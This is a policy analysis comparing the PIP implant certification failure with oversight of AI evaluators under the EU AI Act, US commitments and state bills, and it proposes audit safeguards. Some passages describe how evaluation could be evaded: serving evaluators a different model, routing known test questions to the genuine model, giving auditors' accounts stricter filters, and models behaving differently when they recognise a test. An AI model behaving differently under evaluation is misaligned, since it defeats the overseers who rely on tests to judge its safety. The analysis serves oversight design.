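If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the task away immediately if the body performs it badly. The provider pays the body directly but cannot hire a more lenient one next time, so the body has less reason to please the provider.

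The arrangement will probably cover few systems. When a company builds a system on its own model, AI in Annex I products is excluded, and providers in most other high-risk areas assess their own systems. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as a face recognition service that a large AI developer builds on its own model.

### What Annex VII lets the notified body check

The European Commission's *Annex VII*, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out the assessment procedure for biometric systems. The procedure closely resembles the "full quality assurance" route that PIP used. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system, which covers design, development and testing, and separately reviews the technical documentation for each AI system. If both meet the requirements, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years.

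The notified body has some powers suited to software:

- **Data.** It can have full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, including remotely, where this is relevant and necessary for its work.
- **Tests.** It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model.** It can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. But it must make a reasoned request, and it must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity.

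The condition on access to the model could matter a great deal, because a provider could delay access to the parameters by arguing that the notified body had not yet tried everything else. A body that can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs sees how it behaves in the cases tested. Access to the parameters allows other methods, such as looking inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour or retraining it to see what it can do.

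After certification, the notified body must carry out "periodic audits" to check that the provider still follows its approved quality system. Annex VII sets no interval. The provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, but the annex does not mention unannounced audits, which even the 1993 Directive expressly allowed. A notified body could still write a right to unannounced visits into its contract, though a provider free to choose its notified body could look for one that did not.

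Annex VII does not require sampling of the deployed system either. During an audit, the notified body "may carry out additional tests" of a system it has certified, but the annex does not require the tested version to be the one customers are using. The notified body therefore depends on the provider, which must report any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether a new assessment is necessary. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

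Public authorities have broader powers than notified bodies. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance allows national authorities to inspect companies without notice and obtain product samples. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. But these powers are discretionary, so they do not guarantee that anyone will check a particular system.

AI in medical devices is subject to both the MDR and the AI Act. The notified body follows the MDR's procedure, including unannounced audits and product tests, and adds the AI Act's requirements and most of the checks in its Annex VII. A body that certifies such devices has already gone through a joint assessment under the MDR.

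### Few authorities and probably no designated bodies

Member states have probably not yet designated any notified bodies under the AI Act. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. Accreditation helps a company apply to become a notified body, but does not allow the company to issue certificates as one.

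The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, found that only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a designating authority by 17 June 2026. The Act had required every member state to do so by August 2025.

The European Commission gave these delays and the lack of harmonised standards as reasons for proposing the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The duties for systems listed as high-risk because of their use moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

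Team-NB argued that one more year for products was too little, because legislators had left almost two years "largely unused". It thought designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave a year and a half for the authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess all the medical devices that contain high-risk AI. The notified bodies in Team-NB would benefit from more time, but the slow start of designation under the MDR supports its concern.

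Existing notified bodies for products should ease the problem, because the AI Act lets them assess AI without a separate designation if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the Act's requirements. The original Act gave them this power, but the Digital Omnibus clarified it and required them to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body could continue assessing AI while waiting for a decision.

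The postponement will also let more systems escape assessment. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply until its provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A company can therefore release a biometric system in November 2027 and sell it to private customers for years without a certificate, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

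### Moving medical devices to Section B

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices, which would also end routine unannounced audits, would further amend the AI Act by moving medical devices and in vitro diagnostics from Section A to Section B of Annex I.

*Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, explains that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to medical devices. These requirements cover matters such as training data quality, human oversight and robustness. The Commission would only have to take them into account when adopting more detailed rules under the MDR. Notified bodies that assessed high-risk AI in devices would still have to meet some of the AI Act's criteria for independence and competence.

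The main argument for the change is that manufacturers would no longer have to satisfy two overlapping laws, which Gleiss Lutz welcomed as a considerable relief. The drawback is that AI-specific protection would depend on rules the Commission had not yet written. Oversight of the manufacturer would also depend entirely on the MDR, and the same proposal would weaken the MDR's factory audits.

Parliament and the Council rejected the move in May 2026 when they agreed on the Digital Omnibus, so medical devices remain in Section A. They did move machinery to Section B. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because a product law already protects at least as well. The medical device proposal is still under negotiation, so the legislators could in principle reconsider the move.

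Another part of that proposal could have a similar effect without changing Annex I. It would generally put software used for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment in class I, where manufacturers usually need no notified body. AI in such software would then no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, because the product would not require third-party assessment. It is uncertain how much software this would affect. Gleiss Lutz thinks the exceptions are so broad that most of it could still end up in class IIa.

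### General-purpose models

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of such models. If a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly. The law presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. It does not require the developer to hire an outside evaluator.

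The Commission can evaluate these models itself under Article 92, either to judge whether a model complies when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's availability and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is doubtful because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market.

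The Commission can appoint experts from the scientific panel or elsewhere to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have the relevant expertise and be independent of all AI providers. The Commission selects and pays them. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a similar power to appoint outside experts and auditors for the AI systems it supervises.

The Commission will probably need outside evaluators. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. The Commission estimated that its additional tasks under the Digital Omnibus would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

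Developers can also use outside evaluators under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, while Meta refused. Signatories of its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves.

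A developer must use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator, or justify having none, in its report to the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore question a weak choice, but it does not approve evaluators beforehand.

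The Code's legal effect is limited. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make it generally binding, and its preamble notes that following a code does not create a presumption of conformity. Developers can rely on the Code to show how they meet their obligations, so they still have some reason to follow it.

### The White House accord and state proposals

The United States has no federal system for approving AI evaluators. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

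The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. This may be fine, since auditors need time to prepare. But the standards concern the companies' controls, and it is unclear whether anyone will set requirements for auditors' competence and independence. Without them, a company could meet its commitment by hiring a firm with little experience of testing AI.

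Some state legislators have proposed licensing AI evaluators. In California, SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer with a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

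Such a reward could persuade developers to accept outside checks that the law does not require. It would also make a certificate from a lenient organisation very valuable, and an injured person could lose a claim because of that certificate. The bill tried to limit this danger by letting the attorney general revoke a designation, for example if the organisation lost its independence from the industry or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

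### Who controls the evaluator

The schemes divide control over evaluators in different ways:

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Who approves | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act notified body | Provider, with exceptions for public authorities | Provider | National authority; the Commission decides if there are objections | National authority, or the Commission if the state does not act |
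| Notified body for systems under the AI Office | Commission | Provider | As above | Commission, from the task; designation as above |
| Commission evaluation of a general-purpose model | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Code of Practice | Developer | Normally the developer | Nobody beforehand | Developer |
| White House accord | Company | Presumably the company | Unclear | Presumably the company |
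| SB 813, as introduced | Developer | Presumably the developer | Attorney general | Attorney general, by revoking the designation |

An evaluator under the Code or the accord can lose its client by being too strict, and no public authority clearly has the power to disqualify it for lax evaluations. The AI Act gives authorities that power over notified bodies but largely lets the authorities decide how closely to scrutinize them.

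## Which lessons of PIP apply to AI evaluators

Researchers who design audits for AI companies borrow from many industries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found perhaps the richest analogies in financial auditing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on financial services, education, public health and science.

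Some of this research also draws on medical devices or neighbouring fields. *Public vs Private Bodies* includes the life sciences among nine regimes for high-risk industries, and *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* cites the rules on reporting device incidents. Brundage and colleagues present CE marking as a way to combine a manufacturer's own declaration with outside assessment. They write that a notified body must review a high-risk product's design and perform tests. PIP's route to certification was weaker because TÜV Rheinland had to review the design but did not have to test an implant.

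These works offer general models, so a detailed comparison between PIP and AI evaluation has to rely largely on inference.

### Testing one model and serving another

Most of PIP's silicone implants contained a different gel from the one named in its approved design. A developer could likewise give an evaluator one version of a model and serve its customers a different one.

Similar substitutions already happen without any intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues report that providers swap in weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators, and that updates during an evaluation can invalidate its earlier results. A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it, such as filters and the standing instructions known as a system prompt, so a company can change that behaviour by loosening a filter without altering the model itself.

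*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an outsider could tell from a model's answers that the provider had swapped it for another. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. Statistical comparisons of many answers did better in some cases, but weakened when the provider swapped models for only some requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as PIP's staff tidied the factory only for the auditors.

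Outside checks can also wrongly flag honest providers. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing methods compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings can appear to have substituted the model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes stronger proof of which version an evaluator tested:

1. The developer loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of exactly which software it ran.
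2. The environment calculates the model's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.
3. It runs the evaluator's tests and signs a record linking the fingerprint to the result.
4. After release, the same kind of hardware can sign each answer, so that a user can check that it came from the audited model.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes extending the fingerprints to filters and other settings and keeping a tamper-evident log of every change, which would reveal a loosened filter.

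The technology is only partly ready. Brundage and colleagues note that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried confidential evaluations in secure hardware, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. *Attestable Audits* lets the evaluator test a compressed copy, with proof that it came from the full model. The developer may then deploy the full model, so the tested and deployed versions can still differ.

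AI evaluators can check more easily than TÜV Rheinland could whether a product has changed since it was tested. A laboratory must destroy an implant to analyse its gel, while a computer can check a model's digital fingerprint exactly and at almost no cost. But harmless corrections change the fingerprint too, so someone has to decide which changes require a new test. Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on that.

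### Tests that the developer and the model can see coming

TÜV Rheinland always arranged its visits to PIP in advance. An AI evaluator that needs special access has to do much the same, because the developer must grant it.

Unlike an implant, an AI model may show signs of recognising a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Surprising the developer with a test achieves little if the model still behaves differently during it.

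The simplest safeguard is to open ordinary customer accounts and test the public service without notice. Most evaluators have only public access anyway, according to Brundage and colleagues. This is an advantage for some tests, such as checking whether a company notices a user spreading a harmful project across several accounts, because the evaluator must not receive special treatment.

The main obstacle is legal, because the evaluator may have to break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the evaluator's accounts or sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbors", which would protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

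Tests that resemble ordinary use should also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, though how much this helps is uncertain. Keeping the questions secret is not enough to make a test good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators and customers. In the simulation, secret tests brought most scores closer to customers' satisfaction but moved a few further from it. The paper presents such results as hypotheses to investigate, not predictions.

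Testing the public service also misses whatever the company does before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally. Its example is a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

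Some evaluators have therefore moved into the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team of six from Apollo Research is due to spend four months inside OpenAI.

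PIP could hide its containers for an audit of three or four days, but would have struggled to do so for four months. This suggests that a long stay could partly replace surprise inspections, though that depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. Apollo's access at OpenAI has limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company's agreements with its first four assessors fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

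### Documents in place of the product

TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's procedures on the assumption that they described what happened in the factory. An AI evaluator makes the same assumption if it reads a developer's safety policies and test reports without checking them. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to tell readers how far an audit relies on the company's word:

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
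|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment | Already possible |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with enough investment |
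| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027, with enough investment |

At level 1, auditors test the model but largely accept what the company tells them about everything else. At level 2, they also repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the audited model is the one in use. A fraud like PIP's would presumably pass level 1. The level 2 check on the deployed model might catch it, although auditors at that level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors make regular unannounced inspections only at level 4, while EU law already requires them at least once every five years for makers of breast implants.

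TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's documents but should also have tested its implants. AI evaluators have tended to make the opposite mistake. They mostly test models and see little of how the companies that build them work. Brundage and colleagues warn that a well-behaved model can come from a badly run company. For instance, the company might protect its model files so poorly that a thief could copy them and run the model without its filters. Many AI evaluators therefore need to review company documents as well as test models.

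### Records and computing power

French judges found the most important evidence against TÜV Rheinland in PIP's purchasing records, which showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The closest AI equivalent is to compare a developer's computing power with the training runs it has declared. Brundage and colleagues call this "compute accounting" and see it as a way to find undisclosed models.

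Suppose a developer runs 20,000 AI chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. It declares 18 million for training a new model, 15 million for serving customers, 4 million for experiments and 3 million for maintenance and idle time. That leaves 3.2 million chip-hours, about 7 percent, unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, those hours could supply about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, almost half the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

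The auditor would then look for innocent explanations, such as broken chips or poor record-keeping, and ask whoever sold or rented out the chips to confirm the quantities.

But reconciliation suits implants better than AI. PIP saved more money the more gel it replaced, so a profitable fraud left a large gap. A dangerous change to an AI system may need hardly any computing power. A company can switch off a safety feature in seconds, or adapt an existing model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. It could also rent chips elsewhere without declaring them. Compute accounting can therefore put an upper limit on the size of an undisclosed training run, but it cannot show that the model in use is the one the company declared.

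Detailed compute accounting is also technically hard. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing power on trust. But a level 2 auditor would see records of how the company allocated its computing power, which would allow a rough check like the one above.

An evaluator also needs a way to get records that a company does not want to share. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that evaluators who see only what a developer chooses to show are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They propose that the evaluator list the evidence it needs before it starts testing. The authority that designated the evaluator would check that the requests are proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If records were still missing, the evaluator would have to say what it could not assess, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid result.

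Withholding records can weaken even a public auditor's work, as happened in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about the algorithm the agency used. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency could not supply it completely, credibly or on time.

A right of access does not help with records that outsiders do not know about, such as PIP's second database. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting and even paying employees who report hidden records.

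### Incident reports that bypass the evaluator

PIP reported a steep rise in ruptures to Afssaps, but TÜV Rheinland said that notified bodies did not receive such figures. The EU's AI rules could repeat this split, with incident reports going to the regulator but not to the notified body. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) described how, under the draft AI Act, providers would report severe incidents directly to the national surveillance authority, and the final Act kept that route.

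*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) refers to the similar arrangement for medical devices. In the PIP case, therefore, one organisation regularly visited the factory and a different one received the figures.

An evaluator should therefore have a right to a copy of every serious incident report and to the complaints behind it. Kalkar and colleagues include incident and complaint records in the evidence an evaluator may need, and Brundage and colleagues include past incidents starting at level 2. Requiring the provider to send a copy would add little work, since the provider has to write the report anyway.

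Reports of harm would be harder to interpret for AI than they were for implants. A surgeon can see that an implant has ruptured, and the regulator knows roughly how many implants the company sold. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong, and others may disagree about whether the chatbot caused the harm. But an AI company usually has records of how people use its service and can search them for similar cases, whereas PIP could not inspect implants inside patients.

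Afssaps relied on comparisons between brands and discounted the rise in PIP's own figures. This suggests that an AI evaluator should track each service's incident rate over time, allowing for growth in use and changes in reporting, as well as comparing it with competitors' rates.

### Who should approve the evaluator

A single country designated TÜV Rheinland, and the AI Act also leaves designation to national authorities. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, has a state agency designate evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, but its law does not specify who designates the auditors.

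Under joint designation, several authorities would take part in deciding whether to approve an evaluator. The EU's experience with notified bodies shows that this is feasible and worthwhile, since the first joint teams found failings at every body they visited. Brundage and colleagues suggest a supervisory body with board members appointed by several governments. It could inspect evaluators and remove their accreditation.

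For AI, a joint team should do more than read an evaluator's procedures, or it would repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake when overseeing the evaluator. It could rerun one of the evaluator's past tests and compare the results. Kalkar and colleagues also propose including simulated cases in evaluators' normal work without telling them which ones are simulated, which would serve as an unannounced audit. They would limit each designation to particular kinds of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking tools.

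*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, while private firms handle more routine audits under public oversight. A jurisdiction as large as the EU might need hundreds of staff for this. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 in mid-2026.

These arrangements might not have stopped PIP, since TÜV Rheinland would probably have passed a joint assessment. Clinica's *Time to think again over EU scrutiny measure* argued that even approval by a public authority could not have prevented the fraud. That is plausible if the authority reviewed only the dossier and samples that PIP chose. Joint designation mainly addresses incompetent or overly lenient evaluators, and it does not replace testing the product.

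### Duties to the public and warning signs

Patients had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, and courts took years to establish whether the company owed them anything. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017) noted that national courts had disagreed about certifiers' obligations. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) thought the EU Court of Justice's ruling might increase the uncertainty.

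Most AI evaluators also work under contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators' duties to extend to users and the wider public, as a financial auditor's duties extend to investors. But they worry that evaluators, which are much smaller than the companies they assess, could refuse the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. They favour narrow legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

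A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under such a rule, an evaluator that carelessly overlooked an obvious gap in a company's records, as French courts found TÜV Rheinland had done, would presumably owe the victims nothing.

A written duty to act could reduce the uncertainty for both sides. The courts required TÜV Rheinland to investigate once it had evidence of a problem, but they disagreed about what counted as evidence. A law or contract for AI evaluators could list it in advance:

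- The model or its settings no longer match the fingerprints of the tested version.
- The company cannot explain a large gap in its computing records.
- The rate of serious incidents doubles within three months.
- The company refuses access to relevant records without a good reason.
- An employee or outsider supplies specific evidence of concealment.

Any of these would require the evaluator to investigate by a fixed deadline, inform the authority, and suspend its finding if the company could not resolve the problem. The list is inferred from PIP's history, but some AI research supports parts of it. Brundage and colleagues propose flagging or downgrading a certificate when the system changes materially, and letting auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without justification.

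Confidentiality could weaken such a duty. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Some redactions are justified, because details of a weakness could help criminals. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn how much the evaluators could examine. Neither arrangement should stop an evaluator from warning a public authority in confidence.

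### From designation to a repeat test

An invented case shows how these safeguards could work together. Current EU law does not provide for most of them.

1. An evaluator applies to assess whether chatbots help users carry out cyberattacks. A team from three countries repeats one of its earlier evaluations and gets similar results. The authorities designate the evaluator for this kind of work only.
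2. A developer is about to release a new chatbot. It pays a fee into a common fund, and the fund's administrator chooses the evaluator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.
3. Before testing, the evaluator records its questions, the evidence it needs and the result that would count as a failure, which is help with more than 3 percent of prohibited requests.
4. It sends the chatbot 200 prohibited requests in secure hardware. The chatbot helps with 2 of them, or 1 percent. The hardware signs a record that links this result to the fingerprints of the model and its filters.
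5. The evaluator finds no large gap in the computing records. The authority accepts its report, and the developer releases the chatbot.
6. Six weeks later, the evaluator uses ordinary customer accounts to send 200 new requests of similar difficulty. The chatbot helps with 18, or 9 percent. If its behaviour had not changed, chance would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times.
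7. The evaluator informs the authority and asks for the current fingerprints. The model is the same, but the filter has changed. The developer had loosened it because it was blocking legitimate security work.
8. The evaluator suspends its finding. The developer repairs the filter, and the evaluator tests it with 200 more requests. The chatbot helps with 3, so the evaluator issues a new finding for the new version.

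Nobody in this case lied. The unannounced test showed that the chatbot had become less safe, and the fingerprints showed that a changed filter was the reason. From the fingerprints alone, the evaluator could not have known whether the change affected safety.

A dishonest developer would be harder to catch because it might identify the evaluator's accounts and give them a stricter filter. The evaluator would therefore need accounts that the developer could not trace to it. If the hardware also signed the answers that customers received, the stricter filter would have a different fingerprint from the filter other customers got.

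Who pays for the repeat test also matters. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the common fund for repeat tests that neither the contributing companies nor the original evaluator could veto. An evaluator that depended on the developer for its next contract would have less reason to re-examine a system after release.

### Objections to the comparison

PIP committed deliberate fraud, whereas an AI company may be more likely to make mistakes under commercial pressure. If so, safeguards against deception could cost more than their findings justify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and conclude that an auditor should either state openly which kinds of deception it does not check for or pay for much deeper checks. The concern about cost is a strong objection to applying level 4 everywhere, but a weaker one to fingerprints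 and unannounced tests of the public service, because these also catch honest mistakes.

The lack of settled standards is a more serious difficulty. A laboratory could test whether PIP's implants contained the approved gel, but there is no comparable test for whether a chatbot is safe enough. Kalkar and colleagues found that there were not yet standards or institutions for establishing whether evaluators are competent and their methods valid. They would require evaluators to verify only what evaluators can measure reliably, and add requirements as methods improve.

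The lack of an agreed definition of safety limits the comparison with PIP, but an evaluator can still check whether the tested model is the one in use, whether the computing records are consistent, and whether incidents are increasing. The lessons of PIP apply best to factual questions like these and help much less with deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in evaluating advanced AI probably had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. Kalkar and colleagues write that many evaluators share professional and social circles with developers' staff, which could lead both groups to overlook the same risks. More frequent audits would stretch this small group of evaluators further. Automated tests of public services could save evaluators some time, but they would still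 have to investigate the results.

Surprise access raises security risks that a visit to an implant factory does not. An intruder posing as an inspector, or a careless evaluator, could expose model files worth billions of dollars or information useful for making weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks, secure rooms and dividing sensitive information among auditors. An evaluator could complete the background checks in advance and still choose the day of the visit. Testing the public service without notice avoids most of these risks, because the evaluator sees nothing that a customer could not.

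Strict designation could also create a shortage of evaluators, like the shortage of notified bodies that followed the EU's medical device reform. The consequences might be worse for AI, because the EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from outside testing if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. A shortage could then lead to fewer outside tests rather than longer queues.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore introduce the requirements in stages, adjust them to the evaluator's size and fund new entrants. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor. Under both approaches, some evaluators would be less experienced at first, so it would be more important that somebody repeats a sample of their tests.
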